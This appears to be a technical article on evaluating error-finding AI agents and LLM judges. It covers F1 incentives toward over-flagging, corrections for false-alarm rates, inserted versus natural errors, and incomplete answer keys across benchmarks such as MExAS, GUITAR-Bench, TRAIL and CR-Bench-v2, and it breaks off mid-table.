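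| Extra random reports | Expected precision | Expected recall | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.214 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.219 |
| 35 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.222 |

The gain in F1 is small, and somebody has to check 35 more reports. But a small gain can change a ranking, since two agents with scores of 0.20 and 0.22 might differ only in how much they guess.

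The balanced reviewer has an F1 of 0.80, so another report needs at least a 40% chance of being right to avoid lowering its expected F1. Only one of the 35 steps it has not reported is faulty, so one random guess would lower its expected F1 to 0.73. F1 therefore discourages over-flagging well when an agent is good at the task, but it does so least on hard benchmarks, where all the agents score poorly.

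The same threshold applies to removing reports. The over-flagging reviewer has an F1 of 0.40, so it gains by removing any report with less than a 20% chance of being right. Removing reports at random would lower its expected F1, because a random report has a 25% chance of being right. The same is true of any list with at least one match, since precision, M/N, is higher than the threshold, M/(N + K). To improve its score by shortening its list, an agent must have some idea which reports are more likely to be wrong.

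### Why a weaker agent should report more

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved the general result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a system's probabilities are calibrated, it gets its best expected F1 by reporting everything whose probability of being right is at least half of that best F1. Calibrated means that reports given a 30% chance of being right are right 30% of the time.

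A simple way to find this list is to sort the possible reports by probability and add them one at a time until the next would lower expected F1. In a hypothetical example on the 40-step trace, a stronger agent gives its eight most suspicious steps probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and about 0.03 to each of the rest. A weaker agent gives its top eight 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and about 0.10 to each of the rest. Each agent's probabilities add up to about five, the number of real faults.

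| Steps reported | Stronger agent: expected F1 | Weaker agent: expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The stronger agent scores best with five reports. It should leave out its sixth suspicion, which has a 30% chance of being right, because the threshold by then is 33%. The weaker agent scores best with eight reports, even though the last two each have only a 15% chance of being right. An agent tuned for F1 will therefore send a larger number of doubtful reports when it knows less, although its readers then have more reason to want a short list.

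In the extreme case, an agent can't tell the places apart at all and gives each one the base rate as its probability of containing an error. Lipton and colleagues prove that this agent maximises expected F1 by flagging every place, however rare errors are.

The threshold also depends on the other items in the batch. In Lipton and colleagues' example, an agent should report an item with a 10% chance of being positive if it is the most probable one in its batch. If the batch contains many items with a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the agent should leave the same item out. An agent that follows this rule might report a suspicious step in one trace and ignore an equally suspicious step in another.

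They also encountered the problem when assigning biomedical articles subject terms from a list of 26,853. When they set each term's threshold to maximise macro F1, the average F1 across terms, the system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The system had almost no information about which articles concerned platypuses, so the best threshold for that term was about 0.0002, compared with 0.46 for "Humans", which it predicted well. The predictions looked normal when the researchers maximised micro F1 instead.

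Tuning on a small sample can instead favor an agent that flags too little. On the 40-step trace, an agent that flags one random step has an expected F1 of only 0.04. But it has a one-in-eight chance of being right, which would give it an F1 of 0.33, higher than the 0.22 for flagging everything. A developer who tried several settings on this trace could wrongly conclude that the agent should flag almost nothing. One lucky guess can outscore flagging everything on samples of up to about 60 places when one in eight is faulty, and up to about 10,000 when one in 100 is.

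In a free-text review, an agent can't flag everything, and a random complaint will rarely match anything. But the half-of-F1 rule still applies. On GUITAR-Bench, the precision and recall of Opus 5.5 in the simple harness give an F1 of about 0.17, so another report with a 9% chance of matching an inserted defect would raise its expected score.

### Rewriting a program to repair it

Program repair has a similar problem. Developers usually test a repair with unit tests, small automatic checks of what a program does. A model can pass them by changing only the faulty lines or by rewriting most of the program, just as a reviewer can have perfect recall with a short list of flagged errors or a long one.

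Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, measure the difference. They had language models insert bugs into working programs and kept only the bugs that made the tests fail. Their main test set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each. They left out programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly, and they told the models under test to make as few changes as possible.

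Their first measure, bug-level recall, is the share of bugs that the model fixed. To check each bug, the scorer keeps the model's changes for that bug, applies the known repairs for all the others, and runs the tests. The second measure, edit-level precision, is the share of the model's edited lines that were needed to fix bugs. The model can edit up to two more lines per bug than the known repair does without losing credit, if its fix needs them.

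Suppose a 40-line program has four single-line bugs. A model that corrects only those four lines has a precision and recall of 1.00. If another model changes 20 lines and fixes all four bugs, its recall can still be 1.00. But if each fix needs only one of the changed lines, its precision is 4/20, or 0.20.

The table includes results from a second set of 484 programs with bugs that span several lines. Zhu and colleagues also tested newer models on this set.

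| Test set and model | Programs passing all tests | Recall (bugs) | Precision (edited lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line: GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 71.7% | 39.7% |
| Single-line: DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 71.2% | 45.0% |
| Single-line: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 81.4% | 71.8% |
| Multi-line: GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| Multi-line: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2% | 77.8% | 68.7% |
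| Multi-line: GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 60.9% |
| Multi-line: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.1% | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| Multi-line: Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 83.4% | 77.8% |

On the single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, but Claude's precision was much higher. GPT-5.5 was far more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex on the multi-line bugs, but it still made more unnecessary changes than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed the tests about as often.

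This precision counts edited lines, not reported errors, so a model that correctly identifies a faulty line but rewrites the whole function can still score low. A precision of 39.7% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's diagnoses were wrong. Lines in a failed repair also count against precision, so a low score can reflect bad fixes as well as unnecessary changes. Precision here is a share of lines and recall is a share of bugs, so their harmonic mean would not equal 2M / (N + K), and the half-of-F1 rule would not apply.

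Extra edits can also lower recall, unlike extra entries in an error list. They may break code that worked, or change the program so much that the scorer can't connect a fix to its bug. Zhu and colleagues examined repairs that failed the tests despite containing some correct edits. In 39% of these, the model had fixed every original bug and then introduced a new one.

How much a model rewrites depends heavily on its instructions. When Zhu and colleagues removed the request for minimal changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's ended below 20%. When models had up to three attempts, and in some tests could also see error messages, they fixed more bugs and passed more tests, but in most cases their precision stayed the same or fell. Anthropic's Claude Code had the highest precision among the systems that received test feedback, at only about 50%.

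## What goes wrong when an over-flagging agent is used to measure other systems?

Developers also use an error-finding agent, or checker, to measure other systems, for example to learn which of two coding agents makes fewer mistakes. They usually have no answer key at this stage, so each of the checker's false alarms counts as an error by the system under test.

Suppose system A makes 2 real errors per run and system B makes 6. The checker finds all of them but adds 10 false alarms to every run, so it reports 12 errors for A and 16 for B. B makes three times as many errors as A but appears to make only a third more. If B's developers removed two thirds of its errors, the reported count would fall by only a quarter.

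The difference between the two counts is still correct, at 4 errors per run, because the checker added the same number to both. It shrinks if the checker also misses errors. In general,

expected reports = recall × real errors + false alarms.

With a recall of 0.60, the counts would be 11.2 and 13.6, which differ by only 2.4.

False alarms also add noise. If real errors and false alarms occur independently and at random, the variance of each count equals its mean. The variance of the difference between one run of A and one of B is then 28 with the false alarms and 8 without them. With the false alarms, the developers would need 3.5 times as many runs to measure the difference equally well.

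### Longer runs look worse

A checker tends to wrongly flag some share of the sound steps rather than a fixed number per run, so longer runs collect more false alarms. Suppose that share is 10%, and system A makes fewer errors because it takes extra steps to check its own work. Those extra steps would then add false alarms to system A's error count.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 120 | 40 |
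| Real errors | 2 | 6 |
| Expected false alarms | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| Reported errors | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| Real errors per 100 steps | 1.7 | 15.0 |
| Reported errors per 100 steps | 11.5 | 23.5 |

The better system, A, now has the higher count. Dividing by the number of steps ranks A ahead of B again, but B's error rate per step looks only twice as high as A's when it is nine times as high.

Dividing the number of errors by the length of the trace can mislead even when the checker is perfect, because some kinds of step are much riskier than others. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, annotated traces of agents that answer questions by searching the web. Of the passages where an agent looked for information, 2.9% were errors, compared with 60.5% of those where it chose between candidate answers. An agent that runs more searches before making the same bad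 choice will therefore have a lower error rate per passage.

Paper length was also a problem in *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used a checker based on GPT-5 to count mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. The average per paper at the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. But towards the end of that period, NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file, which gave the checker more text to search. The researchers therefore repeated the count on only the first ten pages of each paper, and the average still rose.

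This makes it unlikely that appendices explain the whole increase, but false alarms per page could also have risen. Some of the checker's false alarms came from unusual notation, or from text recognition that dropped a square root, so papers with more formulas may produce more of them. If recall stayed constant, a fall in precision from 0.95 in 2021 to 0.61 in 2025 would account for the whole increase. That is a large fall, but it can't be ruled out because the researchers published only one precision figure for all years together.

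### When most runs have no errors

Developers may count faulty runs instead of individual errors. Suppose a checker catches 95% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 100 of 2,000 runs are faulty, it flags 95 of those and 190 of the 1,900 clean runs, so its precision is 95/285, or one third.

| Runs that are faulty | Runs that the checker flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 0.90 |
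| 20% | 27% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.09 |

As the system under test improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, and further progress becomes hard to see. Reducing faults from 5% to 1% of runs lowers the share of flagged runs by only about a quarter.

Benchmarks hide over-flagging when faults are much more common in them than in normal use. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit designs written in code, each with one correct and one buggy design. GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of the buggy designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5%, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, compared with 1.8% for Haiku. Because half the designs are buggy, GPT-4.1's precision on the benchmark is 0.63 and Haiku's is 0.98. If only 5% were buggy and these rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.08 for GPT-4.1 and 0.74 for Haiku.

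The refund traces in *trajectory-judge* allow a similar comparison. A scripted agent produces the clean runs, and a program edits one step to create each faulty run, so no one has to label the errors by hand. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types, such as skipping the eligibility check or adding an invented promise to the reply.

| Judge | Recall | False alarms on clean runs | Precision on the test set | Precision if 5% of runs are faulty |
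|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B model, sees only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8B model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Majority of three 14B step checks | 84% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The judge that saw only the reply has a respectable precision of 0.85 on the test set because three quarters of the runs are faulty. If only 5% of runs were faulty, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. The 8B model, a small model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its precision is almost the same as the share of runs that are faulty.

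The perfect scores are less certain than they look. A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the 14B step checker's precision would be 0.55. To be reasonably sure that precision is above 0.90 when 5% of runs are faulty, a developer would need more than 700 clean runs without a false alarm.

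### Correcting a fault rate

If a developer knows how often the checker is wrong, they can correct the share of flagged runs. That share consists of the faulty runs the checker catches and the clean ones it wrongly flags:

flagged share = recall × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate).

Solving for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

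In the example with a 5% fault rate, the checker flags 14.25% of runs, and the formula gives (0.1425 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.05, which matches the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes a derivation.

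When faults are rare, an error in the measured false-alarm rate can change the corrected fault rate a lot. If the developer found 10 false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. If it were 5%, the corrected fault rate would be 10% instead of 5%. If it were above 14.25%, the corrected fault rate would be negative.

When the denominator, recall minus the false-alarm rate, is small, dividing by it magnifies every measurement error. For the 8B judge, it is about zero, so no formula can recover the fault rate from the judge's flags.

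A worse problem arises when the checker makes different mistakes on different systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark test answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose true accuracy was known. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. PPI++, in the last row, starts from each model's accuracy on a sample of graded answers and adjusts it using the judge's marks on the rest.

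| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge marks | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's raw marks put the wrong model ahead, and applying the same correction to both models made the error worse. The judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma, so one set of error rates could not describe both. Using separate rates removed most of the bias, but the correction's denominator for Gemma was only 0.09, and the 95% interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++, which gives a poor judge less weight, identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

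Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model before applying the same correction to them, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. In mathematics, the judge's performance did not differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead when the models were almost equal.

A judge's error rates can also change over time. *trajectory-judge* reran its reply-only judge two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model, and the judge's false alarms on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. A developer who tracked flagged runs during those months could have mistaken the drop for an improvement in the agent.

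### Correcting an error count

For lists of errors, the correction uses precision and recall. Multiplying the reports by precision leaves the real errors that the checker found, and dividing by recall adds an estimate of those it missed:

estimated real errors = reports × precision / recall.

Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision on 60 papers chosen at random from those in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. They examined all 316 reported mistakes in these papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To measure recall, they made three copies of each of five papers by team members and inserted six mistakes into every copy. The checker found an average of 60.0% of these 90 mistakes over three runs.

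The corrected total for the 60 papers is 263 / 0.600, or about 438. The raw count of 316 was probably too low, because it included 53 false alarms but left out an estimated 175 real mistakes. With only 90 inserted mistakes, recall could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, which would put the total between about 375 and 525. The true uncertainty is larger, because all 90 come from five papers.

Comparing two systems requires a separate precision figure for each. In the example at the start of this section, the checker's precision is 2/12 for system A and 6/16 for system B. Multiplying both counts by the pooled precision, 8/28, gives 3.4 and 4.6 errors, so B still appears to make only a third more errors than A. Using each system's own precision gives the correct values of 2 and 6. Someone therefore has to check a sample of reports from every system in the comparison.

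### Does recall on inserted errors carry over to natural ones?

The estimate of 438 assumes that the checker finds natural mistakes as often as inserted ones. This could be wrong if, for example, too many of the inserted mistakes are of types that are easy to find. The checker found 66.7% of inserted mistakes in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in text and 53.8% in cross-references. If the 263 confirmed mistakes have the same mix of types as the reports on all 2,500 papers, correcting each type separately gives a total of about 426, so the mix of types makes little difference.

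Difficulty within each type could matter much more. The natural mistakes had already escaped the papers' authors and reviewers, which suggests that many are hard to notice. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, and GPT-5 identified only 39.1% of them even with ten guesses per paper. If recall on natural mistakes were also 39.1%, the corrected total would be 673.

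Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also found that detection rates differed widely between kinds of inserted error. They put 357 errors into 30 recent papers, and most systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. With the same detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers and 58% of those in machine-learning papers. They warn that their mix of errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally.

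Mahmud tested the assumption more directly by comparing real and inserted bugs in the same 42 circuit designs. Most of the real bugs came from language models that had tried to write the designs. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 inserted ones, so recall was 94.4% for real bugs and 98.2% for inserted bugs. Using the recall for inserted bugs to correct a count of real bugs would make the total only 4% too low, because both recall figures are close to 100%. But it would underestimate the number of missed bugs by about two thirds.

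*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a far larger gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.847 on code changes with inserted bugs and 0.066 on real changes. However, the real changes were much longer, with a median of 117 lines against 5, and their answer key was crude. It treated the places that a later repair altered as bugs, even though repairs often include unrelated tidying. On a different set of 50 real changes, with an answer key written by people, the same model had an F1 of 0.364, so much of the drop may come from the answer key.

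Inserted errors can also differ from natural ones in ways their designers did not foresee. In *trajectory-judge*, a model handled 60 refund requests by itself. The rule checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the model had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops. The 7 runs it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a finished answer, which the inserted faults never did.

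Precision may not carry over either. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that checks references in scientific papers. The tool found 67 of 68 inserted errors with no false alarms, but on 27 real papers it made 1,755 reports, or 65 per paper. A judge model checked 379 of these and rated 14% right, 60% wrong and 26% uncertain. The inserted errors were all broken citations and cross-references, while most reports on the real papers came from a different check, which searches for each cited work by title. A correction based on the inserted errors would have left the count of 1,755 almost unchanged, although most of the reports were probably wrong.

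Most of this evidence suggests that checkers find natural errors less often than inserted ones. If that is true of published papers, the estimate of 438 is too low. The count of 263 confirmed mistakes does not depend on assuming that the two rates are equal, so it is a safer minimum to quote.

### An error is not a failed task

A correct list of errors can still mislead readers who treat each entry as a failure. Wang and colleagues studied research agents by collecting 2,790 traces from three models in two agent frameworks. Language models proposed errors and human experts checked them. The experts marked a passage as an error only if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. They did not count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent later corrected.

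At least one error appeared in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer, 97.3% of the failed runs, and 67.7% of all runs. These figures imply that about 51% of the runs failed, so counting every run with an error as a failure would overstate the failure rate by about 17 percentage points.

In one successful run, the agent had to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the siege of Leningrad. A helper agent claimed to have confirmed all seven talks, but the trace contained too little evidence for this. The main agent accepted the claim and repeated it in its final report, along with the correct title. The experts marked three errors, all from this one claim. They might have marked fewer under TRAIL's rule, which counts only the first instance of a repeated mistake.

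How often a type of error occurs is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Gaps in evidence were the most common type of error in these traces, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as a missed check or an early fixation on one candidate.

Whether a harmless error should count depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In *trajectory-judge*, 175 of the 300 inserted faults left the refund or referral correct. In some of these runs, the agent paid the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible. An auditor of the refund procedure should count that as an error, but someone measuring how often customers receive the right refund should not.

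## What if a false alarm is a real error missing from the answer key?

A false alarm may describe a real error that the annotators left out of the answer key. A thorough agent then gets a low precision score for finding more than the annotators did. This is the most serious objection to treating low precision as a fault in an agent that reports many errors.

On the 40-step trace, suppose new annotators examine the over-flagging reviewer's 15 false alarms and decide that nine of those steps are faulty after all. The answer key grows from five entries to 14. (Step 29, which the balanced reviewer wrongly reported, is not one of the nine.)

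| Reviewer | Old key: precision | Old key: recall | Old key: F1 | New key: precision | New key: recall | New key: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Over-flagging | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The over-flagging reviewer now comes first by a wide margin. Four real errors among the 15 would have been enough to put it ahead, with an F1 of 0.62 against 0.57 for the balanced reviewer.

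However, the new key favours the over-flagging reviewer, because the annotators checked only the steps it had reported and so could not add any errors it had missed. If they also checked the other 20 steps and found six more errors, its recall would fall to 14/20, or 0.70, and so would its F1.

In general, if P is the precision measured against the key and q is the share of unmatched reports that are real errors, then

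true precision = P + q × (1 − P).

For the over-flagging reviewer, that is 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.70. True precision is therefore at least as high as measured precision, provided the matched reports are correct. Measured recall can be too high or too low, because the overlooked errors may be harder or easier for the agent to find than the listed ones. How much the objection matters depends on q, which several research teams have tried to estimate.

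### MExAS: more than half of the false alarms

*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tests agents on exhaustive search, in which an agent must return every document in a large collection that meets a condition. In several of the ten tasks, the condition is an error, such as a claim contradicted by its evidence, a program that fails its tests or a medical note with a wrong diagnosis. About one document in 20 meets the condition. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average F1, 64.4%, with a precision of 60.9% and a recall of 81.9%.

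The researchers sampled 100 false alarms from each task, about a third from each of three agents. A judge model, GPT-6.2 Sol, then read each document and decided whether the dataset's label was right. It rejected the label in 58.5% of cases, but the share differed greatly between tasks. The last column of the table shows the average result of applying the formula above to each agent.

| Task: find every ... | False alarms put down to wrong labels | Measured precision | Precision if the judge is right |
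|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that its articles don't support (HoVer) | 95% | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Program that an online judge rejected | 80% | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Statement that its passage contradicts | 61% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Paper reporting a given drug reaction | 57% | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Medical text with an error (MedQA+) | 48% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Passage citing a given court case (CLERC) | 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

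One HoVer claim states that two plant genera, Pachystegia and Passiflora, are not in the family Passifloraceae. The accompanying article calls Passiflora the type genus of that family, yet the dataset marks the claim as supported. If the judge is right about the whole sample, each agent found, on average, well over twice as many mislabelled claims in HoVer as the key lists, and a precision of 0.21 is almost useless as a measure of the agents.

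CLERC, by contrast, removed one citation from each passage and asked which passages had cited a particular case. The original text shows which ones had, and the judge found no wrong labels among the 100 false alarms. An incomplete key is mostly a danger when the labels depend on how someone interprets a text.

The 58.5% is uncertain because it rests on one model's verdicts. In the programming task, for example, the question asks whether a website's tests accepted a program, and the labels record exactly that. When GPT-6.2 Sol rejects a label of "accepted", it may have found a bug that the tests missed, but the label is still correct because the program passed the tests. It may also have misjudged a working program.

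The judge also comes from the same developer as two of the agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It accepted 61% and 63% of their false alarms as real errors, compared with 52% of those from Opus 5.5. Related models may share mistakes, but Opus also submitted more doubtful findings for the judge to reject. In one run on the contradiction task, Opus's helper agents marked 5,161 documents as "uncertain". Opus checked 30 of them and reported all 5,161. On that task, the judge accepted 36% of Opus's sampled false alarms and 85% of GPT-6 Astra's.

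Wrong labels can change the ranking by precision when the share of real errors among the false alarms differs between agents. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ranking stays intact because every agent faces the same key, but a shared key doesn't guarantee that. In this case the ranking mostly stays the same. Correcting each task separately raises average precision from 0.65 to about 0.90 for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 0.65 to 0.89 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.61 to 0.84 for Opus 5.5.

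### GUITAR-Bench: mostly the best agent

In GUITAR-Bench, agents look for defects inserted into web applications, but the applications also had defects of their own. Wang and colleagues took 20 unmatched reports from each of five agents, half from open-source projects and half from imitations of commercial products. They replayed the agent's actions on the clean and defective versions of the application and inspected the source code. They counted a report as real if it described a genuine defect they had not inserted.

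| Agent | Measured precision | Real defects among 20 unmatched reports | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 31.2% | 11 | 69% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.5% | 8 | 48% |
| Simple harness, GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.6% | 4 | 24% |
| Simple harness, Qwen3.7-Plus | 7.3% | 2 | 17% |
| Simple harness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.0% | 1 | 15% |

The objection is largely right for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. More than half of its apparent false alarms were real errors, close to the 60% assumed for the over-flagging reviewer. For the three agents in the simple harness, 53 of the 60 unmatched reports were wrong, so their low precision was mostly not due to gaps in the key. Correcting the key widens the gap in precision between the most precise agent and the rest.

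With only 20 reports sampled per agent, the figures are rough. Eleven of the 20 from Claude Code with Opus 5.5 were real errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 77%, and the agent's precision anywhere from 53% to 84%. The result also depends on the mix of applications, since eight of this agent's ten sampled reports on the imitations were real, compared with three of ten on the open-source projects.

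This agent made about 163 unmatched reports in all. If 55% were real, about 90 described unlisted defects, although some may be duplicates. The applications could therefore contain nearly as many unlisted defects as inserted ones, and the agent's recall of 72.6% covers only the inserted ones.

### TRAIL: entries that are wrong or in the wrong place

Keys can also contain entries that should not be there. In May 2026, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, a paper by researchers at the company Deepchecks, criticised TRAIL's annotations, mainly for including such entries.

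One of their complaints is that TRAIL's annotators located the same error inconsistently. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators placed the error at the tool's step the first two times and at the step where the model wrote the call the next two times. An agent checking this trace that finds the mistake all four times, but always reports the model's step, gets two matches, two false alarms and two misses.

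The categories also overlap. In another trace, a model skipped a planned search and answered from memory. The annotators listed this twice at the same step, as "goal deviation" and as "instruction non-compliance". An agent that reports it once, under either name, has a recall of 0.50.

Some entries look plainly wrong. The annotators marked one agent for "resource abuse" because it had supposedly kept calling a search tool with an empty string, but the log has two searches, both with real search terms. The first was too specific and failed, and the second was simpler and worked. An agent still gets a match for flagging this step and a miss for correctly passing over it. Wrong entries can therefore make precision too high, and checking only the unmatched reports, as MExAS and GUITAR-Bench do, would never reveal it.

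Deepchecks has an interest in the matter, since the paper also scores the company's own system on TRAIL. The paper illustrates each complaint with a single trace and doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs. The reviewers who rechecked some of TRAIL's traces changed few steps, which suggests that plainly wrong entries are uncommon. But a recheck by people who follow the same instructions won't resolve an ambiguity in them.

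False alarms can also come from an inconsistent standard for what counts as an error. In TRAIL, annotators gave three traces a perfect overall score but still listed errors in them. In one of these traces, the only listed error is a missing formatting tag. If annotators record such minor errors in some traces and ignore them in others, an agent that reports all of them will have some counted as false alarms, even though they are as real as the ones counted as matches.

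### CR-Bench-v2: one known defect per change

The problem is especially serious in code review, because nobody can list everything wrong with a large change to a program. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) included only one known defect per change. They started from real bugs with known repairs and used the version history to find the earlier change that introduced the repaired lines. They kept a bug only if they could trace it to a single change and a language model judged that a careful reviewer could have caught it.

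A judge model classifies each of an agent's comments as a hit on the known defect, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. In the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 found 27% of the known defects in a single pass, with a precision of 3.6%. The judge classified 84% of the same comments as either hits or valid suggestions.

GPT-5.2's precision and recall imply that it made about 7.6 comments per change. Each change had only one known defect, so its precision could not have exceeded 13% even if it had found every known defect.

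*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replaces precision and F1 with two separate figures. The known-defect detection rate is the share of changes for which at least one comment identifies the known defect, and the usefulness rate is the share of comments that are hits or valid suggestions. The researchers tested four models and Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, on 174 changes from 11 open-source Python projects. Each of the four models was tested in a single pass and with self-reflection, in which the model rereads its review and looks for bugs it missed. Three judge models scored every comment.

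| Agent | Known defects found: average | Known defects found: range over judges | Useful comments: average | Useful comments: range over judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, self-reflection | 33.7% | 28–37% | 72.6% | 42–98% |
| GPT-5.2, self-reflection | 33.0% | 32–35% | 89.8% | 80–99% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 26–31% | 86.2% | 78–99% |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-reflection | 21.6% | 20–24% | 68.6% | 39–92% |
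| GPT-OSS 20B, self-reflection | 13.4% | 12–16% | 61.2% | 34–87% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 7–9% | 78.0% | 58–98% |

The best agents found about a third of the known defects. None of the models is among the newest, so newer ones may find more. The defects had also all survived the original human review, since the projects had to repair them later, so an agent's recall on a more typical mixture of errors could be higher. But the bugs and their repairs are public, and the models may have seen some of them in training.

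Measuring how often a reviewer's comments are useful can't replace measuring recall. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful slightly more often than those of GPT-5-mini with self-reflection, but it found only a quarter as many known defects. A team that judged the two reviewers by their comments would not see this difference, because missed defects produce no comments.

The three judges agree fairly well on which comments identify the known defect, but not on which other comments are worth reading. For all nine agents, GPT-5.4 gave the highest usefulness rate and DeepSeek V4 Flash the lowest. The judge's instructions matter even more. Pereira and colleagues rescored GPT-5.2's single-pass comments with three sets of instructions, called balanced, strict and lenient.

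| Judge | Useful: balanced | Useful: strict | Useful: lenient | Known defects found, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 35.4% | 24–31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 38.2% | 44.0% | 26–27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.8% | 41.1% | 15.4% | 22–29% |

Either 15% or 99% of the same comments count as useful, depending on the judge and the instructions. Oddly, all three judges were harsher under the lenient instructions than under the balanced ones. This is probably because only the balanced instructions tell the judge to reserve "noise" for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful.

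Human judgement doesn't settle the matter either. Three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into the three classes, and each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority view on 72%, so it agreed with the developers about as often as they agreed with one another.

The usefulness rate overestimates true precision, even when the judge is right, because it also counts sound advice about style or speed that reports no error. Precision against a single known defect is too low because it treats any other real error as a false alarm. For GPT-5.2's single-pass comments in the first version, the share that described real errors was between 3.6% and 84%, too wide a range to tell whether the agent over-flags.

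### Four remedies

Benchmark makers have four main ways to deal with an incomplete key. None of them establishes both precision and recall.

| Remedy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Check unmatched reports by hand | Yes, if the checkers also sample the matched ones | No |
| Insert known errors | A minimum only | Yes, for errors like the inserted ones |
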